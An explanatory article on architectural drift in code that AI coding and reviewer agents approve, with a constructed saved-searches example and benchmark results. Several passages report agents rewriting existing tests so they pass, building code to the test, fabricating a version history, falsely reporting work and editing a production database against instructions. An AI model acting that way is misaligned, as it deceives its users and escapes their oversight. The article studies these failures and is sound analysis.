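# Why code approved by AI reviewer agents can drift from a project's architecture

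## How a coding loop with a reviewer agent works

A coding loop is a program that repeatedly calls AI agents to plan, write and review a software change until a reviewer agent approves it or the loop reaches a limit. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that agents that write code and agents that review it are now common on GitHub, the code-hosting site. In a survey covered by *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote.

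A reviewer agent can approve a change that runs and passes every test but keeps its data in the wrong place or duplicates something the project already had. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what the agents pass to each other and what programmers mean by a system's architecture.

### Agents, diffs, pull requests and tests

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the folder with a project's files and their history), edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a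 folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model replies with a final message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", instead of another tool call.

The model's message ends the turn, and nothing in this mechanism checks that message against the files. The only project information available to the agent is what has entered its prompt, which includes the files it opened, the output of its commands, and any context file (a text file, such as AGENTS.md, that it loads at the start of each session). The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

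A diff shows the lines that a change adds and removes:

```diff
  def cancel(order):
-     order.status = "closed"
+     order.status = "cancelled"
+     send_email(order.customer, "Your order is cancelled")
```

This diff shows that cancelling an order now sends an email. Someone reading only the diff can't tell whether the project already has a notification system that every other email goes through, because that system's code didn't change and so isn't in the diff.

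A pull request is a change submitted for review before someone merges it into the main copy of the code. It includes the diff, a description and comments. An automated test is a program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected one. A test for the function above might cancel an order and check that its status reads "cancelled". This test would pass regardless of where the function is in the project or how the email is sent.

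### One task, from plan to approval

Suppose the task is "let customers cancel an order". The planner agent goes first. *Phoenix* (Koech, Adam and colleagues, 2026) is unusually exact about what each agent in its system receives, so this section uses it as a guide to the early steps. Phoenix works on GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that users file. Its planner gets the text of the issue, recent comments, a list of the repository's files and excerpts from the files that look most relevant. It returns a plan that gives the files to modify or create, the steps in order, a way to test the result and a risk level.

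The coder agent then gets the plan and the current contents of the files it names, and writes the change. Phoenix runs the test suite on both the old and the new code and counts only the new failures, because many real projects have tests that already fail. If there are new failures, another agent reads the output and writes suggestions, and the coder tries again. Phoenix allows two retries, but stops sooner if the second attempt is identical to the first.

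At this point Phoenix hands the pull request to a person. A loop with a reviewer agent instead makes one more call, to the reviewer, which gets the diff and usually the task, and either approves the diff or requests changes. If it requests changes, its comments go back to the coder, and the tests and review run again on the revised diff.

The stopping rule differs from loop to loop. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose product contains no handwritten code. Codex reviews its own changes, requests further reviews from other agents and revises until all the agent reviewers approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to. Other loops also cap the number of rounds. The experimental teams in *Agents with Feelings?* (2026) stop when a supervisor agent accepts the work or after three revisions. A cap is sensible because a reviewer may well find something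 new on every pass.

In outline:

```
plan = planner(task, file_list, excerpts)
feedback = none
repeat up to MAX_ROUNDS times:
    diff = coder(plan, files_named_in_plan, feedback)
    results = run_tests(diff)
    if results has new failures: feedback = results; start next round
    verdict, comments = reviewer(task, diff, results)
    if verdict is APPROVE: merge(diff) and stop
    feedback = comments
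hand the diff to a person
```

The arguments in brackets are all that each role starts with. The right-hand column below follows from them.

| Role | Receives | Never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Task, file list, excerpts | The finished diff, the test results, the review |
| Coder | Plan, files named in the plan, feedback | Whatever the planner considered but left out of the plan |
| Reviewer | Task, diff, test results | The coder's session, including the files it read and the options it dropped |

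One model can fill all three roles, which then differ only in their prompts and sessions. Agents with access to the repository can also open files that nobody gave them, but they need a reason to look. None of the agents can see information that isn't in the repository. Lopopolo notes that a decision recorded only in a chat thread, or known only to one person, might as well not exist for the agent.

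Developers disagree about what information to give the reviewer agent. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, review works best when the coder and reviewer share no context beforehand. The reviewer starts from the diff, without the specification, and works out the rest by reading code. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request, and about 58% of them are severe, meaning logic errors, missing edge cases or security holes. The coder, which knows what the user asked for, then decides which findings to act on. These results are good evidence that a reviewer agent can find faults in code from the same model, but they don't measure whether it notices breaches of the project's design.

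### Caucus V1

*Caucus V1* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a small loop of this kind that Meiklejohn finished building in April 2026. It has two agents, one that implements the task and one that reviews the work. Both are from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, and run in the cloud, where they can change code, open pull requests and wait for test results. The loop has no planner, so Meiklejohn types the task into a web page.

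A coordinating program sends the task to the implementer, which changes the code, opens a pull request and returns its address in a short block of structured data. The program passes this data to the reviewer, which returns a decision along with links to its comments. If the reviewer requests changes, the program fetches the current comments from GitHub and includes them in the implementer's next task, so that the revision doesn't depend on what either agent retains from earlier rounds. The cycle ends when the reviewer approves or the loop reaches a safety cap.

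Every handoff also carries a counter that Meiklejohn calls the actorClock. A value of `{"implement": 2, "review": 1}` means the implementer has acted twice and the reviewer once. The implementer can tell from this that it is revising an existing pull request and shouldn't start over. Both sessions keep running between rounds, and if one is no longer running, the program stops with an error instead of starting a replacement.

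Nearly all of this machinery protects the exchange between the agents, where Meiklejohn expected trouble. The program checks only that the reviewer's output has the right basic structure before acting on the decision it contains. Meiklejohn lists this as an open problem, writing that the system relies on a reviewer's approval "more than it probably should".

### A loop that tests the running application

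Anthropic has described a loop that puts far more effort into judging and builds whole applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. A planner expands the prompt into a product specification but avoids technical detail, since a mistake there would spread into everything built on it. A generator writes the code one feature at a time. Before each piece of work, the generator and an evaluator agree in writing on what "done" will mean. Their agreement for a level editor in a game-making program had 27 criteria.

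The evaluator then uses a browser-control tool to click through the running application as a user would, and checks the state of the database. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and sends the work back if any of the four scores is below the threshold. The first versions of the evaluator found real problems but argued that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer running it went through several rounds of reading logs and rewriting its prompt before finding its grades reasonable.

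An approval here rests on an agreed list and observed behaviour, which is much more evidence than an approval in Caucus has. But most of that evidence concerns what the application does rather than how it is designed. Each application was also built from scratch, so there was no older design for new code to break, as there would be if a team added a feature to a five-year-old system.

Some loops use a judge with an even narrower job. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a Cursor system in which planners assign tasks to hundreds of workers. The workers complete their tasks without considering the overall project, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decides whether the work should continue.

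### Architecture and drift

The architecture of a system is how it divides into parts, which parts may depend on which, and where it keeps its data. A common arrangement for a web backend, the part of a website that runs on the company's servers, has four layers:

```
routes         receive web requests and send back responses
   ↓
services       apply the business rules, e.g. refuse to cancel a shipped order
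   ↓
repositories   read and write stored data
   ↓
database       holds the data
```

When a customer cancels an order, a route takes the order number from the request and calls a service. The service checks that the order hasn't shipped, then calls a repository, which updates the record in the database. (A repository here is a module of code that handles stored data, not the repository that holds the project's files.) The database and the repositories form the storage layer, the only code meant to access stored data.

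A design rule is a requirement on how code is built. Two rules for this backend might be that only the repository layer may use the database driver (the library a program uses to access its database) and that routes call services, never repositories. The rules exist so that the team can make later changes, such as logging every cancellation or moving to another database, in one place. A route that updates the database directly will work when someone merges it, but the team will miss it when they move to another database. Lopopolo's team has stricter rules, which divide each area of the product into six layers and permit only a fixed list of dependencies between them.

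Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, defined an architecture as a set of elements, a form and a rationale. The elements process data, hold it or connect other elements. The form is the set of constraints on the elements, and the rationale is the reason for those constraints. An agent that reads only the code can find the elements, but it can only guess at the form. For example, if no route in the project calls a repository, that may be a rule or a coincidence. The rationale is often missing from the code. Perry and Wolf complained that software architects had to work from a single view of their systems, the implementation, and that it is very hard to recover the architecture from all the detail. An agent with only the source files has the same difficulty.

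They also introduced the term "drift" and distinguished it from "erosion". Erosion comes from violating the architecture, which they compared to removing load-bearing walls, while drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. Drift does less immediate damage, but it makes the system less coherent and harder to adapt, and people violate the design more easily once it has become obscure.

Later writers have mostly let the distinction go. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) treats the two words together as names for the growing gap between the intended and the built architecture, and Ahmad, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Degradation*, found the definitions in the literature fragmented. For someone running a coding loop the broad sense of drift, a growing gap between the intended architecture and the code, is the practical one. A route that bypasses the storage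 layer widens the gap whether the agent ignored the rule or never knew of it. (Lin uses "drift" for something else, an agent losing focus during a long task.)

Measuring architectural erosion requires an intended architecture to compare the code with. Open-source projects don't offer one at scale, so *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) instead counts structural warning signs in Java projects, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. A reviewer agent also has nothing to compare the code with if nobody has told it what the intended design is.

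### Three questions behind one approval

Approval can mean that the code runs, that it does the task, or that it fits the design. Existing tests mostly cover whether the code runs. Checking that it does the task requires new tests written for that task, or trying the feature, as Anthropic's evaluator does. Checking that it fits the design requires knowing the intended architecture, which a diff and a set of passing tests don't supply. The reviewer in Caucus returns one decision for all of this, so an approval doesn't show which of these questions the reviewer considered.

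Koech and colleagues ran Phoenix on 42 real issues from 14 open-source projects, and none of its changes caused a new test failure. For Java projects without build tools on the machine, they judged this by reading the code. When they inspected the pull requests by hand, they found that about half made targeted edits to real modules, while the other half put generic scaffolding at invented locations, typically a file called `src/core/config.py`, and did not fix the reported bug.

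The problem started with the planner, which ranked files by the words their paths shared with the issue text and made up a path when no words matched. The coder then worked from that plan, and the tests passed because code that nothing else uses rarely breaks anything.

In a separate trial on 24 benchmark issues, Koech and colleagues added issue-specific tests after Phoenix had finished, and 18 of its changes passed. Such tests would have exposed the scaffolding, which left the bug in place, but not a route that cancels orders correctly by writing directly to the database.

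## What drift looks like in a change that passes its tests

Drift is easiest to see by following a single change from the task into production. The example below, including its code, is invented to show each step. Reports from real projects come later in the section.

### A constructed example: saved searches

An online shop has a backend with the same four layers as before. Its database is PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server program, and only the repository layer may use it. The backend runs on four identical servers, and a program called a load balancer sends each request to one of them at random.

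The task is "let customers save searches", so that someone who keeps looking for red shoes in size 42 can repeat the search with one click. The planner writes a sensible plan, with a way to store searches, a route that saves one, a route that lists them, and some tests. The plan doesn't name a database, since the shop has only one.

The coder works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can't connect to other machines. When the coder writes a repository function and runs it, it fails with "connection refused" because the sandbox has no PostgreSQL server. The existing tests don't need a database because they use mocks, which return prepared answers in place of a real component.

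SQLite gets around the obstacle. As DeployHQ's *Using Claude Code with SQLite* explains, PostgreSQL is a long-running server process that listens on a network port and admits only known users, while a SQLite database is a single file with no server and no port. Python also comes with SQLite support, so there is nothing to install. The coder drops the repository function and writes a new module:

```diff
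+ # storage/saved_searches.py
+ import sqlite3, time
+
+ DB_PATH = "saved_searches.db"
+
+ def _run(sql, args):
+     for attempt in range(5):
+         try:
+             with sqlite3.connect(DB_PATH) as db:
+                 db.execute("CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS searches"
+                            " (customer_id INTEGER, query TEXT)")
+                 return db.execute(sql, args).fetchall()
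+         except sqlite3.OperationalError:
+             time.sleep(0.1 * 2 ** attempt)
+     raise RuntimeError("saved searches unavailable")
+
+ def save(customer_id, query):
+     _run("INSERT INTO searches VALUES (?, ?)", (customer_id, query))
+
+ def list_for(customer_id):
+     rows = _run("SELECT query FROM searches WHERE customer_id = ?",
+                 (customer_id,))
+     return [row[0] for row in rows]
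```

It also adds a test, which saves a search and reads it back:

```diff
+ def test_saved_search_comes_back():
+     save(7, "red shoes size 42")
+     assert "red shoes size 42" in list_for(7)
```

The new test and all the old ones pass. Line by line, the code is decent. It passes values to the database safely, and if the file is locked, it waits a little longer before each new attempt. The shop's repository layer already has retry code, so this retry loop duplicates it, but someone who saw only the diff could easily take the loop for extra care.

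The right change would have been shorter. It needed a migration (a script that changes the database's structure) to add a table, and a repository file with two functions that use the same connection as every other repository. If the coder couldn't test that in its sandbox, it should have stopped and reported the problem.

An agent could plausibly choose SQLite here. Amplifying, a site that records which tools coding agents recommend, let Claude Code choose the database for several sample projects. Claude Code picked PostgreSQL in 73 of 125 responses and SQLite in 20. These tests used older models, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and none of the models had just failed to connect to PostgreSQL.

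An agent can also write code that stores nothing. *FullStack-Agent* (2026), a study of agents that build whole web applications, found that the most common kind of backend error, making up 34.3% of the total, was a response that looked correct although the code had neither read from the database nor written to it. Such code would also pass a test that checks only the response.

### What goes wrong in production

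Each of the shop's servers has its own disk, so each gets its own `saved_searches.db`. If a customer's save request goes to server 2, the search exists on server 2 and nowhere else. When the customer comes back, the load balancer again picks one of the n servers at random, and only one of them has the data:

```
P(search found)   = 1/n
P(search missing) = 1 - 1/n
```

| Servers | Reads that find the search | Reads that miss it |
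|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |

With four servers, 75% of reads miss. The design works only on a single machine, which is what the coder's test used.

A miss doesn't cause an error. The module creates its table if the table doesn't exist, so a server that has never stored a search for this customer returns an empty list and reports success. A customer who loads the page five times has a 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, chance of seeing the search at least once, so customers will complain that their searches appear and disappear. A developer who tries to reproduce the problem on a laptop won't see it.

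Some teams set the load balancer to keep each customer on the same server. This would hide the fault until someone replaced that server.

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an equally quiet failure in a real music app built with Claude Code. The app was supposed to mark each concert as live when it started. A background job checked the schedule every 60 seconds, but the production system lacked the data files for time zones, so the job could not work out any start time. It skipped every concert without logging an error. As with the saved searches, the code depended on something that was different in production.

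Redeployment is worse for the shop than the missed reads. Many teams deploy by starting new containers, which are packaged copies of the application with their own temporary files, and deleting the old ones. This also deletes the SQLite files, so if the shop deploys every day, no saved search lasts longer than a day.

The team could keep the files on a disk that outlives the containers, but this can also cause problems. A Hacker News thread quotes a post by an online shop that ran on SQLite. Its deployments start the new container before stopping the old one, so both briefly have the same database files open. Eleven pushes to the main branch within two hours made several deployments overlap.

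Backups and transactions don't cover the new store either. The shop's nightly backup copies only PostgreSQL, so after a disk failure the team can restore orders and customers but not saved searches. A transaction is a group of writes that a database applies either completely or not at all. If saving a search also signed the customer up for a weekly email, recorded in PostgreSQL, and the sign-up failed, PostgreSQL would undo its own writes but the search would stay in the SQLite file. Similarly, deleting a customer's account removes the customer's rows from PostgreSQL but leaves their searches in SQLite.

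The reviewer can't see any of this when looking at the change. Explain Analyze's *Death by a Thousand Cuts* gives the example of a table that an agent designed to record every posting a web scraper sees on every run. The change had two approvals, passed its tests and spent a day in a staging environment. The harm depended on volume and time, "both of which are zero when the PR is open."

### A second copy of something the shop already has

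The next example is constructed too. The shop wants to email customers when an item in a saved search gets cheaper. It already has a `notifications` module that sends all its email. The coder opens only the files that deal with searches, misses `notifications`, and writes `alerts/mailer.py`, which formats a message, sends it through the shop's email provider and retries if sending fails.

The tests pass, and this time the feature also works in production, on any number of servers. Problems begin when someone changes one of the two copies but not the other.

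| When | What the team does | Order emails (`notifications`) | Price alerts (`alerts/mailer.py`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Merges the price alerts | Work | Work |
| Month 2 | Adds an unsubscribe check to `notifications` | Skip people who have unsubscribed | Still go to those people |
| Month 5 | Moves to another email provider | Use the new provider | Stop when the old account closes |

The developer adds the unsubscribe check in the right place but leaves the second mailer without one. Every test still passes because each module's tests cover only that module. To avoid the mistake, the developer would have to know that the second mailer exists.

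A handbook on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, gives a small real example. The tech lead who wrote it kept seeing agents write their own server request when asked for a delete button, although the project already had a shared function for that request. Both versions worked. A week later, someone changed the format of the server's response and updated only one version.

Duplicated data can stay hidden in the same way. In the music app, a migration written by another coding tool, Cursor, inserted concerts that already existed, because it required venue names to match exactly and one version of a name began with "The". The database had 288 of these duplicates before Meiklejohn noticed. One evening the duplicate of a concert went live before the original, so people who had signed up for the original got no notification.

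Sometimes the program runs the copy and never uses the code that was requested. *Building to the Test* (2026) studied agents that had to deliver a software library. When the agents could run the tests as they worked, they put the behavior the tests checked directly into a throwaway demo, and either left the library unused or never wrote it.

### What developers have reported

The closest real case to the saved searches also comes from the freeCodeCamp handbook. The tech lead was reviewing a pull request that added three new API endpoints, addresses where other programs send requests. The diff was clean and the tests passed. The team had spent the previous quarter moving from MongoDB to MySQL, and the project had a version of its login-checking code for each. New endpoints were supposed to use the MySQL version, but the agent had used the MongoDB version for all three.

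The tests passed because the user records were still in both databases during the move. The tech lead noticed the problem only on a second reading. The schedule for the move was in a six-month-old chat thread, and the rule about new endpoints wasn't written down anywhere. This fault is milder than the one in the constructed example, since the agent chose an old database that really existed and no customer lost data. But every new endpoint on the old database would have made that database harder to switch off.

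The handbook describes two more changes of this kind:

- An agent built a form for creating events and wrote new dropdown menus for it. The team had a folder of shared interface components with nearly identical ones, but the agent had loaded only the form's own files.
- In a backend with a strict order of layers (route, controller, app, repo), an agent had a controller call repo functions directly, skipping the layer that handles permissions and business logic. The agent had also written tests for this shortcut, and they passed.

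The tech lead worried that once a change that skipped the layer was merged, later agents would copy it. The handbook is one person's undated account, though it cites a changelog from April 2026. People caught these faults in review before the team had a reviewer agent, so the faults are evidence of what coders do, not of what a reviewer agent lets through.

For *I Let Claude Code Write 10 Features Without Reading Any Diffs*, Peleskov started with a public web application template that had 60 passing tests covering 90% of the code. Peleskov asked Claude Code for ten features in a row, accepted every change unread and ran every command it suggested. The experiment took 33 minutes.

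After three features the tests still passed, but Claude Code had rewritten some of them, so checks on the original login process now matched the new code. After six features the project had new `webhooks/`, `audit/` and `storage/` modules. By the tenth, Claude Code was adding a job queue (Celery), a separate data store to support it (Redis), a new service in the deployment files and a retry policy, all to send one email in the background.

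By then the tests no longer ran, because the code for the sixth feature imported boto3, a library nobody had installed. A loop that runs the tests every round would have caught this immediately but missed the rewritten checks, so the early part of the experiment is more worrying for someone who runs such a loop. Peleskov's setup had no reviewer and was meant to imitate a careless team, so it shows what an agent can do to a design unsupervised, not what usually happens.

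Searches of the web and research papers found no dated, first-hand report of a swapped store in a loop with a reviewer. The saved-searches example therefore shows how the failure could happen but isn't evidence that it has. The failure may be rare, or teams may fix it without writing about it.

The closest reported case in which a reviewer approved the change comes from Salesforce, where a team used coding agents to develop a tool for designing mobile apps. An agent misread a requirement and built everything consistently on that misreading. The code passed its tests, the reviewer approved the diff, and the mistake reached production. The mistake was in what the feature did rather than where it stored its data, but the tests and the review both missed it, as they would have to for a swapped data store to reach production.

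Agents also get the database wrong outside merged code. In a forum post titled *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user reports that an agent gave bad advice because it assumed that the development and production versions of an application shared one database, even though the project's notes documented that they didn't.

### Where these failures fit in a taxonomy

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues from the public trackers of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code, and confirmed 547 as safety failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use. They derived 33 types of risk from these failures and 185 research papers. One issue can belong to several types.

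Drift comes mainly under Architectural Degradation, which has two sub-types. A Structural Design Flaw is code that the software needs but that uses a seriously bad structure. Unwarranted Abstraction is an over-engineered solution to a trivial task. Three other types often come with them. The examples in this section fit as follows:

| What happened | Type | Issues with this type, of 547 |
|---|---|---|
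| Searches in SQLite; a second mailer | Architectural Degradation (Structural Design Flaw) | 25 |
| A job queue and a data store for one email | Architectural Degradation (Unwarranted Abstraction) | the same 25 |
| Any of these, if someone had told the agent the rule | Constraint & Instruction Violation | 221 |
| Old tests rewritten to match new code | Evasive Repair | 13 |
| An agent presents unverified work as ready for production | False Assurance | 50 |

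The difference between the first and third rows affects whether writing the rule down would help. If nobody has told the coder that all data belongs in PostgreSQL, the SQLite module is a design flaw, and writing the rule down might prevent it. If the rule was already in its instructions, writing it down again probably won't help much. In one issue of this kind from the collection, a user told an agent to keep the existing architecture of a data-collection layer, and the agent rewrote the layer anyway. When the new code crashed, the agent made up a version history to explain the crash.

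Another issue describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure on Microsoft Azure for a small development dataset. The agent didn't check what already existed, and created duplicate storage accounts and an oversized database. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

The 25 issues are about 5% of the total, but this doesn't mean that drift makes up 5% of agents' mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas point out that public issues lean towards failures that are severe and easy to see, and that you can't calculate a failure rate from a collection of failures. People are much less likely to file an issue about a second mailer that works than about an agent deleting their files.

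*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, has a similar gap because it counted a problem only when the developer objected to it in the conversation. In 38% of the 16,118 problems it found, the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 23% it gave a false report of its own work, and in 10% it went beyond the task. The large share of broken instructions agrees with the issue trackers. But a developer who never noticed the SQLite file would not have objected to it, so the study would not have counted it as a problem.

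### Signs to look for in the diff

Several of these changes leave marks that a person can find in a minute or two, without understanding the whole design.

| Sign | Where to look | In the saved-searches change |
|---|---|---|
| New dependency | The project's package list, and the import lines | Only `import sqlite3`, because SQLite support comes with Python |
| New store | File paths, database addresses, `CREATE TABLE` outside a migration, new services in the deployment files | `DB_PATH` and `CREATE TABLE` |
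| New top-level folder | The list of added files | `storage/` |
| Edited old tests | Changed or deleted lines in existing test files | None |

Two Git commands cover the last two rows, assuming that the main branch is called `main` and the tests are in `tests/`:

```
# files that the change adds
git diff main...HEAD --name-only --diff-filter=A

# existing test files that it edits, deletes or moves
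git diff main...HEAD --name-only --diff-filter=MDR -- tests/
```

The import lines are worth reading as well as the package list. SQLite never appears in the list, and neither did the boto3 library in Peleskov's experiment, because Claude Code imported it without adding it to the project.

A new folder matters more in a project that has rules about folders. *ContextCov* (2026) uses the example of Microsoft's code editor VS Code, which has such rules in its instructions for agents. New files in one main part of the code may go only into certain subfolders, and no component may directly use another component's storage keys.

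Edited tests need a closer look than the other signs because agents change tests so often. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of agents' commits (saved sets of changes) add or change test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Most of these changes may be good practice, but it is suspicious if an old check now expects a different result and the task gave no reason for it. New mocks are also worth questioning, because a test that uses a mock of the database will pass whichever database the real code uses. Agents add mocks in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% of other test commits.

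These signs are reasons to check whether somebody decided to change the architecture before the change appeared in the diff. They don't prove that the change is wrong. A shop that adds image uploads, for example, may really need a new data store.

The signs are also absent from much of the drift. The three endpoints that used MongoDB had none, because the old login code was already in the project and importing it looked normal. The controller that skipped a layer added no store or package. Some breaches never appear in a diff. Meiklejohn had repeatedly told Claude Code to make all database changes through migrations, but during a concert that the app had failed to mark as live, the agent connected to the production database and changed the record directly.

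## How often passing code breaks the design

The examples so far show that code can pass its tests and still break a project's design. Four studies from April to October 2026 measured how often this happens. Each study gave coding agents a set of tasks, ran the tests, and separately checked the finished work against rules the tests didn't cover.

Of the changes that passed their tests, the share that broke at least one rule ranged from under 1% to over 85%, depending on the study. Most of this spread comes from what the rules covered, how many applied to each task, and whether the agent knew them. Passing tests can therefore be anything from decent evidence that a change follows the design to almost no evidence.

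### Rules buried in old code reviews

Researchers usually score coding agents with benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which takes real issues from open-source projects and counts an issue as resolved if the agent's change passes the tests. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (April 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues present SWE-Shield, a benchmark that adds a second score for design. They built it from the code reviews of six projects, including the web framework Django. A language model searched the reviews for design advice and turned it into general constraints. Human annotators then checked which constraints applied to which issues, which left 495 issues with 1,787 constraints.

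Each constraint describes a design problem, one or more accepted solutions, and when each solution applies. For example, one Django constraint requires a file-locking function to catch only `BlockingIOError`, not the much broader `OSError`.

A Django issue about duplicate results from database queries illustrates the problem. An early fix added a call to `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop repeated rows. It passed every test and the maintainers accepted it. Developers later noticed that it didn't handle duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL and reverted it. The issue then stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three possible solutions and chose one based on `Exists()`.

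Yu and colleagues gave this issue to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent also used `distinct()` and passed all the benchmark's tests, so SWE-bench would count the issue as resolved. The reason to reject the fix was in the project's history, and nothing in the tests or the issue text pointed to it.

The main experiment covered seven combinations of agent and model. The first four rows below come from a harder set of issues than the last three, so the pass rates aren't comparable between the two groups.

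| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Passed and satisfied every applicable constraint | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 23% | 53% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30% | 14% | 45% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi-K2 | 18% | 8% | 41% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 5% | 35% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 35% | 45% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 30% | 41% |
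| Lingxi, Kimi-K2 | 70% | 26% | 36% |

In six of the seven setups, fewer than half of the resolved issues fully satisfied the design constraints. The rest either violated at least one constraint or had none that applied. Among all of Gemini 3 Pro's changes, including those that didn't pass, 43% satisfied every constraint that applied, 36% violated at least one, and 21% had no applicable constraint.

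### Whether passing makes compliance more likely

Even if many passing changes break the design, passing could still be a useful sign, as long as failing changes break it much more often. Yu and colleagues tested this with Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two yes-or-no properties go together. It is 0 if knowing one property tells you nothing about the other and 1 if knowing one settles the other. For a table with two rows and two columns, the formula is:

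```
V = sqrt(χ² / n)
```

Here n is the number of changes, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the counts are from what you would expect if the properties were unrelated. Take an invented set of 200 changes:

| | Satisfies the design | Violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 55 | 45 |
| Fails the tests | 45 | 55 |

If the two properties were unrelated, every cell would hold 50. Each cell differs from that by 5, so χ² is 4 × 5²/50 = 2, and V is √(2/200) = 0.1. A V of 0.1 can mean that 55% of passing changes comply, compared with 45% of failing ones.

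The actual values were mostly even smaller. V was below 0.07 in six setups and 0.12 in the seventh, and none of the results was statistically significant. On this evidence, knowing that a change passed its tests barely helps predict whether it follows the project's design.

One weakness is that language models judged compliance. Three models voted on each pair of change and constraint. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 318 changes and agreed with 81% of the verdicts. That is respectable, but random errors in the verdicts push V towards zero, so more accurate verdicts might have shown a somewhat stronger link.

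*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) compared the architecture scores that language model judges gave with the results of a program that checks which parts of the code import which, and found only a weak correlation. In 11 of 90 trials, the program found no violations, but the judge still scored compliance at 5 or lower. Those low scores may reflect problems that imports don't reveal, or they may be wrong.

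SWE-Shield also lacks a human baseline. Yu and colleagues found that some changes the projects' own developers had approved didn't fully follow the constraints either, but they don't report how many.

### The same tasks with and without the rule

In *SWE-Gate*, a benchmark from September 2026, He, Wang and colleagues used tests instead of a judge. They also started from requests that reviewers had made in real pull requests. For each request, they found a suitable place in another project where it would also apply, planted a bug there, and wrote two sets of tests. The functional tests check that the bug is gone, and the constraint tests check that the repair does what the reviewer would have asked for.

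In one task, a function that exports a table accepts data types it can't handle. The functional test checks that the function now raises an error for such a type. The constraint requires the error message to name the type, so the constraint test checks the message for "complex128". An agent that raises an error without naming the type passes the functional test but fails the constraint test.

The benchmark has 303 such tasks in 75 Python projects. For each one, He and colleagues made sure that one repair passes both sets of tests and that another, equally natural, passes only the functional tests. They report two success rates:

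```
functional success rate = repairs that pass the functional tests / all tasks
joint success rate      = repairs that pass both sets of tests / all tasks
```

The gap between the two rates is the share of repairs that look finished but break the rule. Each model tried every task twice, once with the constraint in its instructions and once without, and the hidden tests were the same both times.

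| Model | Constraint in the prompt? | Functional success | Joint success | Passing repairs that broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 75.6% | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 74.9% | 52.8% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 70.0% | 38.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 66.7% | 42.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No | 71.6% | 36.3% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Yes | 61.7% | 39.6% | 35.8% |
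| GPT-4o-mini | No | 15.8% | 3.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 9.2% | 4.3% | 53.6% |

Without the constraint in the prompt, 346 of the 706 repairs that passed the functional tests broke it, or 49%, as calculated from the published rates. Including the constraint lowered this to 221 of 644, or 34%, so many passing repairs still broke a rule the agent had been given.

Yu and colleagues found much the same when they gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their changes. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes that violated a constraint fell from 37% to 31%, and no model's share fell below 30%. In one case, the constraint required the agent to reuse the project's existing code for finding minimum and maximum values. The agent's revised change used that code in some situations and its own version in others, a smaller example of the duplication caused by the second mailer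 in the previous section.

Both studies also found that most models solved fewer of the underlying problems when the prompt included the constraints. The drop was largest for GPT-5.4-mini in SWE-Gate, at about ten percentage points. He et al. suggest that an extra requirement makes the repair harder or steers the agent away from a simpler fix that would have worked. They ran each task only once per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

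The 34% and 49% are not estimates for everyday work, because He and colleagues rejected any candidate task in which every sensible repair would satisfy the constraint. Every task in the benchmark therefore has a tempting wrong answer. About half of the constraints concern how code reports errors, and nearly half concern data formats and types (some count as both). These are real design requirements, but most are much more local than a rule like "all customer data belongs in PostgreSQL".

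### Ten instructions at once

In practice, an agent rarely gets just one rule. The benchmark *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten models on 358 tasks from 23 projects. Each task comes with instructions like those developers write, such as which files to leave alone, which tests to run and what to report at the end. Each task has about ten checklist items on average, and some check whether the agent did things in the right order. Fixed rules decide the simpler items, and a language model judges the others. On a sample of 480 items, the judging model agreed with the majority of five engineers 89% of the time.

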